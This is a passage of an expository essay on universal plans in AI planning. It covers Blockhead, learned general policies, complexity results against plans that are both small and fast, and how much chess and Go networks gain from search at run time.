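The first rule applies at most eight times, after which every misplaced block is on the table. Finishing the word then takes at most eight more moves. The circuit uses 126 gates to compute which blocks have something on top of them and which are standing on another block. It uses eight more to compute which blocks are in place, 33 to choose a block for the first rule, and 16 for the second. The total is 183 gates, whereas a typical yes-or-no plan over the 4,596,553 arrangements would need about 200,000. For 45 different blocks, the same design takes about 4,200 gates.

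This plan sometimes wastes a move by putting a block on the table when the block could have gone straight onto the tower. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard as the number of blocks grows, so there is no reason to expect an equally simple circuit to find it. But Ginsberg objected to the number of situations a plan must cover, and this plan covers them all with two rules.

### How Blockhead copies a stack

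Chapman answered the fruitcake problem with a program called Blockhead. He generalized the task slightly, so that the program copies whatever stack is furthest to the right. His demonstration used 45 blocks, with 45! (about 10^56) configurations, and he reports that Blockhead acts correctly in every one.

The program consists of a visual system and a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit has no access to the scene as a whole. It receives information only about places that carry a visual marker, which is a pointer to a spot in the image. For each marker, the visual system reports whether the spot is a block, the table or free space, and which letter is on the block. It also reports whether two markers are at the same spot. The circuit can move the markers with four operators:

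| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Warp | puts one marker where another one is |
| Walk | moves a marker a set distance in a given direction |
| Jump | moves a marker to the next object in a given direction, or reports that there is none |
| Find | puts a marker on a spot with given properties, such as a block with the letter K |

Blockhead's only physical action is to put the block at one marker on top of whatever is at another. It copies a stack as follows:

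1. It finds any block with the first marker and walks the marker down, one block's height at a time, until it reaches the table. It walks back up one step, then jumps right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It passes the letter on that block to the find operator, which puts a second marker on a block with the same letter.
3. It warps a third marker to the second, walks it up until it is in midair, and brings it back one step, to the top of whatever is piled on the chosen block.
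4. If the second and third markers are at the same spot, the chosen block is clear. Otherwise Blockhead moves the top block to the table, where a fourth marker always stays, and checks again.
5. It puts the chosen block at a fifth marker, which starts on the table and afterwards stays at the top of the growing copy.
6. It walks the first marker up one block. If the marker is in free space, the copy is complete. If not, the program returns to the second step.

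### What makes the circuit so small

Chapman gave most of the credit to leaving irrelevant details out. A conventional program would start from a database of facts such as "block 648 is on block 1673", and so distinguish an enormous number of states. But somebody digging a block out from under a pile doesn't care which blocks are in the pile. The alternative, which Agre calls deictic representation in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing, as "the block I'm digging out" rather than as block 648. A marker therefore works much like Schoppers's variable Y, since one routine serves for whichever block is there at the time.

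Chapman went further and blamed the apparent difficulty of the problem on representation itself. The 183-gate circuit is evidence against this, because it works from the kind of facts he complained about. A planner that generates and compares states one by one has trouble with a full description, but a circuit can take that description as input and ignore most of the distinctions in it.

Blockhead also depends on memory. The markers record how far the program has got, so the circuit can deal with a few readings at a time and reuse the same gates for every block. This takes longer, because a marker has to move past all ten blocks to find the top of a ten-block pile. Chapman used more time to save space, whereas Schoppers did the reverse. Memory can also go out of date. If a baby knocked over the half-built copy, the fifth marker would be left pointing at empty air, and the routine as Chapman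 describes it includes no check for that, a problem the memoryless tree for three blocks does not have.

The find operator also needs hardware that grows with the image, because it locates a K anywhere in the scene in one step. Chapman's 152 gates don't include that hardware. In the program, the visual system read the blocks directly from the simulator's data, a shortcut Chapman acknowledged. He argued that his operators, apart from reading letters, were independent of the domain, fitted what was known about human vision, and could run efficiently on parallel hardware. Colours could replace the letters without changing the problem. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about Nilsson, whose sensors were useful only for this one task.

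Robotics researchers have continued to study the line between sensing and deciding. *Reactivity and statefulness* revisits Michael Erdmann's theory of action-based sensors, which can serve as reactive plans on their own. Some plans have no such sensor, and the paper examines how to transform some of those plans into sets of sensors.

Whether Blockhead is a universal plan depends on what counts as a situation and an action. If a situation is an arrangement of blocks and the only action is moving a block, then Blockhead takes many steps to work out each action. Ginsberg's circuits respond at once and contain no memory elements, so on this description Blockhead computes the plan rather than storing it. If moving a marker is also an action, and a situation is the contents of the markers and the program's memory, then the central circuit is a complete stored plan over a far smaller set of situations.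 On either description, Blockhead acts correctly in 10^56 configurations without being a huge machine.

Chapman wrote Blockhead, a trivial program for a trivial problem, in a day, and its visual system ignored noise, motion and the separation of objects from their background. He thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice, and couldn't detect certain kinds of novel situation. He hoped that research on learning would address all of these. He also granted that Pengi's architecture was good at getting about in the world but not at solving problems, and that many tasks require people to make and use plans. These concessions leave much of Ginsberg's argument unaffected, since Ginsberg was mainly concerned with problem-solving.

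### Rules for every instance of a domain

Later researchers looked for compact plans that a program could build automatically. In 1998, Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Roveri and Paolo Traverso stored universal plans as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a decision tree that tests its inputs in a fixed order and stores identical subtrees only once. A full tree for checking whether an odd number of twenty sensors are on contains over a million tests. The diagram contains 39, because after each test the rest of the check depends only on whether the count so far is odd or even. The reduction in size depends on the function having such repetition. The counting argument also applies to diagrams, so a typical function still needs an enormous one.

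Research on general policies goes further and tries to find one plan that solves a whole domain. In the blocks world, the domain consists of the available actions and relations like "on", and an instance adds particular blocks, a starting arrangement and a goal. A general policy must work for any number of blocks. In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) give one for removing every block above a block A. It uses two features of the situation, H, which is true if the gripper is holding a block, and n, the number of blocks above A.

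- {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases}
- {H} → {not H}

The left side of each rule is a condition, and the right side describes how the features must change. Any feature that the right side omits must stay the same. Under the first rule, an agent with an empty gripper picks up a block from above A. Under the second, it must put the block down somewhere that isn't above A, because n must not change. No rule increases n, so the agent can't go on forever. If the second rule allowed n to change, the agent could pick up the same block and put it back indefinitely.

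Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson doesn't seem to apply to n because, although n is not a raw sensor reading, nobody designed it for this task. A program generated 13,579 candidate features by combining the domain's relations according to a general grammar, and the learning algorithm picked n and one other using a single example plan. The process took about ten seconds.

Bonet and Geffner tried the method on 34 domains and found general policies in 20. The policy for the full blocks world, with arbitrary goals, has 24 rules over seven features. It was learned from instances with ten blocks and solved all thirty test instances, which had 20 to 45 blocks. In a few states the rules didn't lead directly to a next action, and the program needed a short local search. Three of the 14 failures were timeouts. In the other eleven domains, the policy needed a step that changed none of the available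 features, and Bonet and Geffner suspect that in most of these domains their grammar can't express the necessary features.

Neural networks have extended the approach to much larger instances. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network to score each available action, using instances with at most 29 blocks. The network solved all 90 test instances by taking the highest-scoring action at every step, without search. The largest instance had 488 blocks and more than 10^1,100 arrangements. LAMA, a conventional planner, solved 61 per cent of the same instances. The number of learned parameters doesn't change with the number of blocks, although the computation for each step does.

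The results were much worse for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where the network solved 14 per cent of the instances without search and 32 per cent with it. Aichmüller and colleagues think a compact, nearly perfect policy is hard or impossible to learn in such domains. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) gets round some of the limits on what a network can express by adding a search at each step that takes little computation, so that the policy chooses among states several moves away. The paper reports better results than earlier learned policies and LAMA, but the agent does some of its planning while it acts.

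Success on a benchmark also depends on which instances it includes. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard language for describing planning domains has no way to specify the set of instances. Researchers usually define the set implicitly, through a fixed collection or a program that generates instances. In a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, for example, the generator always starts with every nut loose. A policy can therefore exploit regularities that come from the generator. Symbolic rules are easier to check for such reliance than networks are, because a person can read the rules and sometimes prove them correct.

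### The planner is a small program too

Ginsberg asked whether his counting argument also implied that planning was impossible, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He thought it did not, because people can solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do" and a machine could presumably imitate their methods. He admitted that this argument was delicate.

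The counting argument against universal plans also creates a difficulty for planning at run time. Suppose an agent with fifty sensors uses a planner that fits in a megabyte. There are about 2^8,000,000 programs of that size, but about 2^(10^15) possible plans for when to take a single action, so planners of that size can produce only a tiny fraction of those plans. If the agent needed a typical plan, thinking at run time wouldn't help. If the planner can produce the behaviour the agent needs, that behaviour has a description no longer than the planner and its account of the domain combined, so it isn't typical. The count then gives no reason to think that the behaviour needs a large circuit.

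Jonsson and Backstrom apply this point by taking a planner that finds shortest plans and modifying it to output only the first action. The agent runs it again after every move. The plans have to be the shortest ones, because otherwise each action might undo the last. The program also takes the domain and the goal as inputs, so it is the same size for every problem, and it prescribes an action in every situation. It is therefore a universal plan, if a universal plan is defined as a function, and it takes up almost no space.

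Ginsberg would have called it an ordinary planner, and he had already excluded calls to a planner. The program is small enough to store, but it doesn't qualify because it may take exponentially long to produce an action, whereas his circuits respond at once. A program that finishes quickly can be unrolled into a circuit not much larger than the number of steps it takes, so a fast planner would give him the small circuit he doubted existed. Unrolling a slow planner gives a huge circuit, and counting can't determine whether a smaller one exists. The dispute is therefore about whether a description as short as a planner's can also produce actions fast enough to use.

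## What complexity theory says about plans that are both small and fast

A complete decision tree is fast to use but may be enormous, while a planner that the agent reruns before every move is small but may be slow. Nobody in the 1989 exchange proved whether a plan could be both small and fast. In 1996 Jonsson and Backstrom proved that in general it can't, assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept. Their theorem concerns domains with short, regular descriptions, so Chapman's objection to Ginsberg's count, that real tasks aren't arbitrary functions, doesn't apply to it.

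### Measuring size, speed and preparation

Complexity theorists measure a procedure by how the time and memory it needs grow with the size of its input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, such as the cube. For an input of size 100, the cube is a million, while an exponential such as 2^100 is about 10^30. Polynomial space is the same kind of limit on memory. A procedure can stay within this limit and still take exponentially many steps, because it can reuse the same memory, for example to try every setting of a row of switches in turn.

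A universal plan is fast if it produces each action in time polynomial in the size of the domain's description (its list of facts and actions). It is small if the program, its stored data and its working memory all fit in space polynomial in that size.

A proof against stored plans has to show that even unlimited preparation can't always produce a good plan that is both small and quick to use. Showing that good plans are hard to find isn't enough, because a designer can spend years on one. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, uses the halting problem to illustrate how an answer can be hard to find but small to store. No program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, yet the answer for any one program takes a single bit to store.

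Theorists represent such preparation as advice, a helper string that a program receives along with its input. The string may be arbitrarily hard to compute, but it can depend only on the length of the input, and its own length must be polynomial in that length. The class P/poly contains the problems that programs can solve in polynomial time with such advice. Circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, can solve exactly the same problems, so advice closely matches Ginsberg's stored circuit.

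### Plans that are only small or only fast

Jonsson and Backstrom call a universal plan sound if it meets their stricter definition, which allows only executable actions and correct reports of success. Soundness is a weak requirement, since a plan that gives up in every situation short of the goal meets it. They therefore added acceptance-completeness, which requires that an agent following the plan reach the goal in finitely many steps from any situation where the goal is reachable. They also defined rejection-completeness, which requires the plan to give up eventually when the goal is unreachable, and a strong form, which requires it to give up at once. An agent might want the strong form because useless actions could hurt its chances of reaching some other goal.

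A fast plan is easy to design if it does not also have to be small. For each situation, the designer works out a shortest solution and stores its first action in a balanced decision tree. The tree is exponentially large but quick to consult.

If a plan has to be small but not fast, the agent can use a shortest-plan planner and rerun it after every move. The shortest solution may be exponentially long. In a domain whose actions work like a binary counter, for example, getting from zero to the highest number with twenty facts takes over a million actions. The planner doesn't need to store a solution that is too long for its memory. To find out whether the goal is within a million steps, it can try each possible halfway state and check whether each half can be done in at most half a million, using the same memory for both. Twenty rounds of halving reduce the problem to single steps. This method,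 due to Walter Savitch, needs only polynomial space, though it can take exponentially long.

Jonsson and Backstrom give a small example of what goes wrong if the planner's solutions aren't the shortest. In a version with a door and a light in place of their letters, the agent wants the door open. Whether the light is on or off, the planner proposes flipping the light switch and then opening the door. This plan would work if the agent carried it out to the end, but an agent that replans after each action will flip the switch forever and never open the door. With shortest solutions, every action leaves the agent one step nearer the goal, so this can't happen.

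Therefore, any domain in which a planner can find shortest solutions in polynomial time has a universal plan that is both small and fast. Jonsson and Backstrom left open what happens in general when some solution is easy to find but a shortest one is hard.

### Satisfiability as a planning domain

The main proof uses the satisfiability problem. A formula consists of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x or y or not z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Satisfiability is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed choice. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, since a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others.

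For each number of variables n, Jonsson and Backstrom construct one planning domain with one goal. There are at most 8n³ possible clauses, because each of the three places can hold any variable or its negation. The domain has a fact for each clause, which records whether the agent has marked it as satisfied, and two facts for each variable, which record whether it has the value true or the value false. The agent has two kinds of action:

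- It can give a variable a value, true or false, if the variable has none yet.
- It can mark a clause as satisfied if it hasn't done so already and the value of one of the variables makes the clause true.

The goal is for every possible clause to be marked. A particular formula affects only the starting situation, in which every clause that doesn't occur in the formula is already marked. For example, three variables give 216 possible clauses, so for the formula "(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)", 214 are marked at the start. The agent can make z true and then mark the two remaining clauses, finishing in three moves. No action can undo the choice of a value, so for a harder formula one wrong choice can put the goal permanently out of reach.

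Suppose that for every n there were a small, fast, acceptance-complete universal plan. To test a formula, someone could write down its starting situation, get an action from the plan, work out the result on paper, and repeat. Each action makes one more fact true, so after at most 8n³ + 2n actions the plan must either report success or fail. If it reports success, the chosen values satisfy the formula, and completeness guarantees success whenever the formula is satisfiable. The whole test takes polynomial time.

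The same plan serves every formula with n variables, so it counts as polynomial advice. Satisfiability, along with everything else in NP, would then be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether there is something with an easily checked property. Problems higher up alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as whether White has a chess move such that, for every reply, White can give mate. Theorists widely believe that each extra alternation allows harder problems. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, if NP were inside P/poly, every problem in the hierarchy could be expressed with one "there is" followed by one "for every". Nobody has proved that this is false, but it would be a great surprise if it were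 true.

### How much the theorem rules out

Ginsberg's count covered arbitrary functions, but here the right responses follow from two kinds of action, neither of which has more than two preconditions or ever makes a fact false. Planning in such domains is in NP. Planning in general is thought to be much harder, because it is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a program can solve in polynomial space. Solutions in these restricted domains are also short, so the difficulty doesn't come from exponentially long plans. A compact, regular description of a domain therefore doesn't guarantee a small, fast plan. Schoppers's variables can't guarantee one in the general case, and neither can any other method of compression, because advice may take any form.

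The theorem is conditional, however. If P equalled NP, a short program could quickly find shortest solutions in every domain of this restricted kind, and the agent could rerun it. The theorem also rules out only a polynomial bound that holds for every n, so it gives no figure for a robot with twenty sensors. Ginsberg's method does give figures, but only for typical functions.

The result is also a worst-case one. An acceptance-complete plan must succeed from every situation in which success is possible, so a single failure disqualifies it. The proof doesn't exclude a small plan that fails only on a few peculiar formulas, and it doesn't apply to domains in which nobody can pose satisfiability problems. Jonsson and Backstrom warned against reading the result too negatively. They thought universal plans could well have great advantages in rapidly changing domains, and they wanted to know which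 planning problems have efficient universal plans.

### Shortest solutions in the blocks world

The blocks world seems to have efficient universal plans. The two-rule plan for "fruitcake" is acceptance-complete, and the number of gates in its circuit grows roughly as the square of the number of blocks. But Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, had already proved a limit on such plans. As Jonsson and Backstrom restate it, unless NP is inside P/poly, some blocks-world goal has no small, fast universal plan that always produces a shortest solution.

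Selman's result is compatible with the two rules because they sometimes waste moves. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the agent wants A on D and C on B. A and C are each sitting where the other has to go. The shortest solution puts one of them on the table and takes three moves. A plan in the style of the two rules puts both on the table and takes four. When many towers block one another in this way, setting down one block can free several others, so finding a shortest solution requires choosing well which blocks to set down. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) showed that finding a shortest solution stays NP-hard even when the goal specifies the position of every block.

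In this domain, an agent with a small, fast plan can always reach the goal in at most twice the minimum number of moves, because every misplaced block has to move at least once in any solution and the fruitcake rules move it at most twice. In Jonsson and Backstrom's satisfiability domains, by contrast, a small, fast plan would sometimes fail to find any solution. But those domains are artificial, while Selman's theorem is about the field's standard example.

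Selman also looked briefly at universal plans with an internal state, which can respond to the past as well as the present. Jonsson and Backstrom describe his results as not encouraging. Blockhead's markers are a memory of this kind and help it copy a stack, but Selman's results suggest that memory doesn't solve the problem in general.

### Acting at random, or just to fill the time

Jonsson and Bäckström suggested giving the plan a source of random numbers. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, developed this idea for symmetric domains, in which the agent can undo any action with a single action. The blocks world is symmetric under a suitable description, but the satisfiability domains are not, because a variable keeps its value.

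In their universal plan, the agent repeatedly moves to a random neighbouring state and adds one to a counter. It stops when it reaches the goal or the counter hits a limit. Since every move is reversible, the agent can't get trapped. If the goal is reachable, the expected number of moves needed to reach it is at most the number of states times the number of links between them. If the limit is a hundred times that bound, then by Markov's inequality the agent will miss a reachable goal at most one time in a hundred.

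This plan is small and produces each move quickly, but it can take an enormous number of moves. With only ten yes-or-no facts, the crudest limit on that number is more than 50 billion. Jonsson and colleagues also give a tighter limit, about a billion if the domain has ten actions. No method could be quick in every symmetric domain, because in some the shortest solution is exponentially long. Even in symmetric domains, deciding whether a solution exists is PSPACE-complete.

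Stocplan, a planner based on the random walk, was compared with Graphplan, one of the fastest planners of the time. Graphplan was clearly better in the blocks world. Stocplan could handle larger instances of a domain with exponentially long solutions, and it did comparatively well on the longest instance of a sliding-tile puzzle. The comparison wasn't quite fair to Graphplan, which always returned a shortest plan.

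Neither solution length nor the number of states predicted Stocplan's running time. Jonsson and colleagues suspected that it depends on the share of available actions that lead towards the goal. In the domain with very long solutions, one of the agent's two choices at each point is right. In the worst case in the blocks world, only one choice is right among nearly all the combinations of a block and a place to put it.

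Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, describe a way to do without the random numbers. While an ordinary planner works out the next useful action, however long that takes, the agent repeatedly takes some action and undoes it. The agent always acts promptly, and the method uses only polynomial space. They call it "to some extent a nonsense algorithm", which is fair, since the agent is planning at run time and filling the wait with useless actions. It still meets the formal requirements, which limit the time per action but not the number of actions. A definition of speed useful for a robot would have to limit both.

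### One starting situation or all of them

The limits on universal plans apply to planners too. If a planner were small and always fast, and taking the first action it gave each time led to the goal, then rerunning it after each action would give the kind of universal plan that Jonsson and Bäckström think impossible. Bäckström and Jonsson prove a more direct version, assuming only that P differs from NP. They show that no single planner can produce even the first action of a solution in polynomial time for every problem known to be solvable.

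The proof uses another planning problem built from a formula. The agent's first action commits it to proving either that the formula is satisfiable or that it isn't. To prove it satisfiable, the agent chooses values for the variables and checks off the clauses. To prove it unsatisfiable, the agent counts through all 2^n combinations of values and points to a false clause for each. One of the two proofs always exists, so the problem always has a solution. But the agent can't reach the goal after a wrong first action, so any method that quickly finds the right one also quickly solves satisfiability.

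If a designer knows the formula beforehand, the agent needs to store only n + 1 bits. One bit records whether the formula is satisfiable, and the other n record a satisfying choice of values if there is one. With these, a simple program can produce each action of a complete solution in polynomial time, even when the solution is exponentially long because it has to count through every combination.

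The original satisfiability domains show the same contrast. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, point out that every situation from which the goal is reachable has a solution of at most 8n³ + 2n actions, but no small, fast plan covers all these situations unless the hierarchy collapses. A designer who expects the agent to start from one of a thousand particular formulas can store a thousand solutions. The difficulty comes from having to be ready for any of up to 2^(8n³) formulas. Ginsberg drew a similar distinction between preparing for likely contingencies and preparing for everything, and here a proof supports it.

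If the designer insists on a particular solution, it can also be too large to store. Bäckström and Jonsson take the binary counter and give the agent two versions of every counting action, differing only in how they set one irrelevant fact. A solution with n counting facts then involves 2^n − 1 free choices, and nearly all solutions have no description of polynomial length. This repeats Ginsberg's count and has the same limitation, because the solution that always uses the first version is as good as any other and can be described in a sentence.

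Choosing a convenient solution doesn't always help, though. Bäckström and Jonsson construct a problem whose only solution goes through every formula with n variables and shows at predictable points whether each one is satisfiable. If a small representation of that solution let us quickly look up any action, we could also quickly look up whether any of these formulas is satisfiable, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Generating the actions in order is easy because only one action is possible at each point. A small universal plan can therefore generate a long sequence one action at a time without giving us a quick way to find the millionth action directly.

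### When actions have uncertain results

Later work extends the limits to domains in which chance affects the result of an action. Researchers model such a domain as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each result and a reward for each state. A policy assigns an action to every state, so it is a universal plan. Liberatore proved that some of these processes have short descriptions but no optimal policy that fits in a circuit of polynomial size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly reports that neural networks with a fixed number of layers can compactly represent how some domains work but not the optimal policy for them.

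Even a policy that is decent rather than optimal can be impossible to make both small and fast, as Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) showed in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. They started from an interrogation in which a verifier with limited computing power flips coins and asks questions of a prover with unlimited power. For every problem in PSPACE, there is an interrogation in which an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, while a false claim almost always fails, whatever the prover replies.

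Allender and colleagues turn the verifier into the agent's environment. The state is the content of the verifier's memory, the agent acts by sending a 0 or a 1, and it earns a reward only if the verifier accepts. Each fact about the next state depends on a small, fixed number of facts about the current state, so the domain has a short description.

A small circuit that earned a reasonable share of the possible reward could then replace the all-powerful prover. Anyone with the circuit could simulate the interrogation many times and accept the claim if any run succeeded. Small circuits could thus solve every problem in PSPACE, which theorists consider even less likely than small circuits solving every problem in NP. Even a policy that earned only one part in n^10 of the optimum would be enough, because false claims succeed far more rarely than that.

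Allender and colleagues add that one can choose the underlying problem so that every small circuit does badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states. This goes beyond a worst-case result, but "non-negligible" is a technical term, and the fraction may still be small. They also choose the problem for its difficulty, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often a small policy would fail in a domain chosen for its usefulness.

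## Imperfect stored plans, and what thinking at run time adds

Those theorems are mostly about the worst case, so in an ordinary domain a plan may still be small and fast if it can make some mistakes. Ginsberg thought an approximate universal plan, which always gives an action but sometimes a poor one, was "entirely reasonable" for playing a video game, the kind of task for which Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi. In a fast game, a fairly good move made in time is usually more useful than a perfect one that comes too late.

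He saw inflexibility as the drawback. If the agent has a minute to spare before its next move, an approximate plan gives it no way to use that time. He called a task cognitive if an agent can do better at it by spending more mental effort, and non-cognitive if it can't. He expected an approximate plan to be too restrictive in general for cognitive tasks.

This criterion depends on the agent as well as the task. A chess program with a complete endgame tablebase gains nothing by thinking about a position the tablebase covers, while a person may gain a lot from thinking about the same position. Any task stops being cognitive for an agent whose stored plan is already perfect. People play chess better when they think longer, but that doesn't rule out a stored plan that plays well. Ginsberg needed a separate reason to expect that no such plan could exist, and he took it from the game itself.

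### The objection from chess

A chess player who sees a winning combination might reason that if she attacks her opponent's queen, it has to go to a certain square, and then she can force checkmate. Her opponent may choose to lose the queen instead, but the player can work out that case later, since she will be winning anyway. Ginsberg pointed out that a universal planner can't postpone this work, because it must prepare in detail for every combination of replies, including the bad ones.

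He added that the right move in one position is likely to be very different from the right move in a nearby position, where a piece stands one square away or has changed colour. He therefore saw no reason to believe that a reasonable number of gates could express the plan. A small circuit can check whether an odd number of sensors are active, even though changing any one sensor changes the answer. But that check follows a simple rule, and nobody had a comparable rule for good chess moves.

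Neural networks now provide a test. A network passes a description of a game position through a fixed series of layers, and training adjusts its parameters until the outputs match a large set of examples. A policy network outputs a probability for each move, and a value network estimates the result of the game. A program that always plays the policy network's most probable move has an approximate universal plan, because it chooses a move in every position with the same amount of computation, though some of those moves are bad.

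Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built such a program from a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from online games, for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. They then trained transformers to predict these evaluations. The largest has 270 million parameters, which take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes each. The program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the best one, without examining the opponent's replies.

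It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have been recalling the answers. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2,895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master", because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

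Even on the cautious description, a half-gigabyte file is enough to play at master strength, whereas exact tables for just seven pieces need 18.4 terabytes. Ginsberg inferred that a plan must be very large because neighbouring positions often need different moves. That inference failed, at least for plans that may make mistakes, though his premise may still be true. A network can handle these differences by computing intermediate facts that also change when a piece moves. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found signals inside one network that tend to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate. The network needs no separate entries for the opponent's replies, good or bad, because the same parameters handle them all.

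### The same network with and without search

If chess is a cognitive task in Ginsberg's sense, a program with such a network should still improve when it has time to think. The usual way to use that time is Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program runs many simulations. In each one, it follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as promising and moves that the program has tried less often. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average evaluation of every move that led there. If simulations find a strong reply to a move that looked good at first, that move's average falls and the program tries it less often. At the end, the program typically plays the move it has tried most.

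In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made the comparison in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, using AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, which rose to 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Taken literally, the gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

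The network alone had a rating close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Two years of better training had nearly made up for the lack of search, and adding search to the better network raised its rating by 2,130 points.

Ruoss and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in chess on two networks besides their own. One was AlphaZero's network, from the successor of AlphaGo Zero, and the other was from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. The "value" column gives results for a program that looks one move ahead and picks the position with the best evaluation.

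| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Their own transformer had a rating of 2,299 in this tournament. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, had 2,935.

Stored policies have improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters whose design fits the geometry of the board. In a tournament with ratings anchored to the earlier transformer's 2,299, it reached 2,374 by playing its top move and 2,466 by comparing positions one move ahead. AlphaZero needed 400 simulations to reach about 2,466, although in a tournament with different entrants.

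The better network also made search stronger. Monroe and colleagues put it into the full Leela engine, which then rated over 100 points higher than it did with an older network at each of three time controls. Versions of the engine with the new design won three online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. All the top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on yet another scale.

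How much a program gains from more search depends on how much it has already searched. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small 6.32-million-parameter network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors, then measured its strength against Stockfish 13 at five levels of search.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
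|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points. At the two highest levels, Braun ran several simulations at once, which saves time but prevents them from using each other's results. This may explain part of the slowdown in rating gains. Even so, the first hundred simulations clearly raised the rating much more than the last ninety thousand. Braun estimates that the largest search still takes under five seconds.

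Only the part of Ginsberg's expectation about thinking at run time proved correct. In every comparison, the agent with the stored plan performed considerably better when it also had time to search. By his criterion, chess and Go are cognitive tasks for all of these programs, including those that already play well without search.

### What the network misses

A network without search makes more mistakes where looking ahead would help. Lin and colleagues tested a Leela network on puzzles that ask for a forced checkmate. It solved 99.6 per cent of the mates in one move, 89.0 per cent of the mates in three and 70.7 per cent of the mates in five. Needing five correct moves explains only a little of this decline, because a network that was right 99.6 per cent of the time at each move would still solve 98 per cent of the mates in five.

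The network can also miss a checkmate available in one move. In one position, it assigned the queen capture that gives checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that it had overestimated one pawn's defensive role. Searching one move ahead would have corrected the error.

Training may be partly to blame for such errors, since these networks learn to imitate the results of a search that they don't have when they play without one. Miłosz and colleagues therefore gave a Leela network extra training in games without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and on mates in four from 77 to 81 per cent, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. The newly solved puzzles were ones the original network had nearly got right, and none were puzzles where it had given the winning move a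 probability below about 5 per cent.

They also trained a version on puzzles alone, which solved puzzles better than any other model in their study but lost about 260 rating points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to overall strength, and we can't infer the number of lost wins from the failures on long mates.

A policy without memory has another weakness, which Ruoss and colleagues noticed in winning positions. Their training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or fifteen. The program could start on one mate, switch to another at the next move, and continue this way until it drew or even lost. Jonsson and Backstrom illustrated the same problem with a planner whose solutions aren't the shortest. Ruoss and colleagues therefore checked whether the top five moves all had a predicted score above 99 per cent. If they did, and Stockfish's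 evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's move. In effect, they labelled a class of situations and stored a call to a planner for it, which is Nilsson's method rather than a pure universal plan.

A network this size may also work out its responses very quickly instead of storing them. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence from a study by Jenner and others that a Leela network represents future moves internally while it chooses the present one. Its layers would then be carrying out a short piece of thinking. The network still counts as a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition, but the evidence suggests that compact plans are possible in chess partly because they can include a limited amount of look-ahead.

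### Poker: a coarse plan refined during play

Poker programs combine preparation and run-time thinking more explicitly. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet almost any amount, so the game has about 10^161 decision points. A good player also has to randomise, or the opponent could infer the player's cards from the bets. The stored plan therefore gives probabilities for actions rather than a single action.

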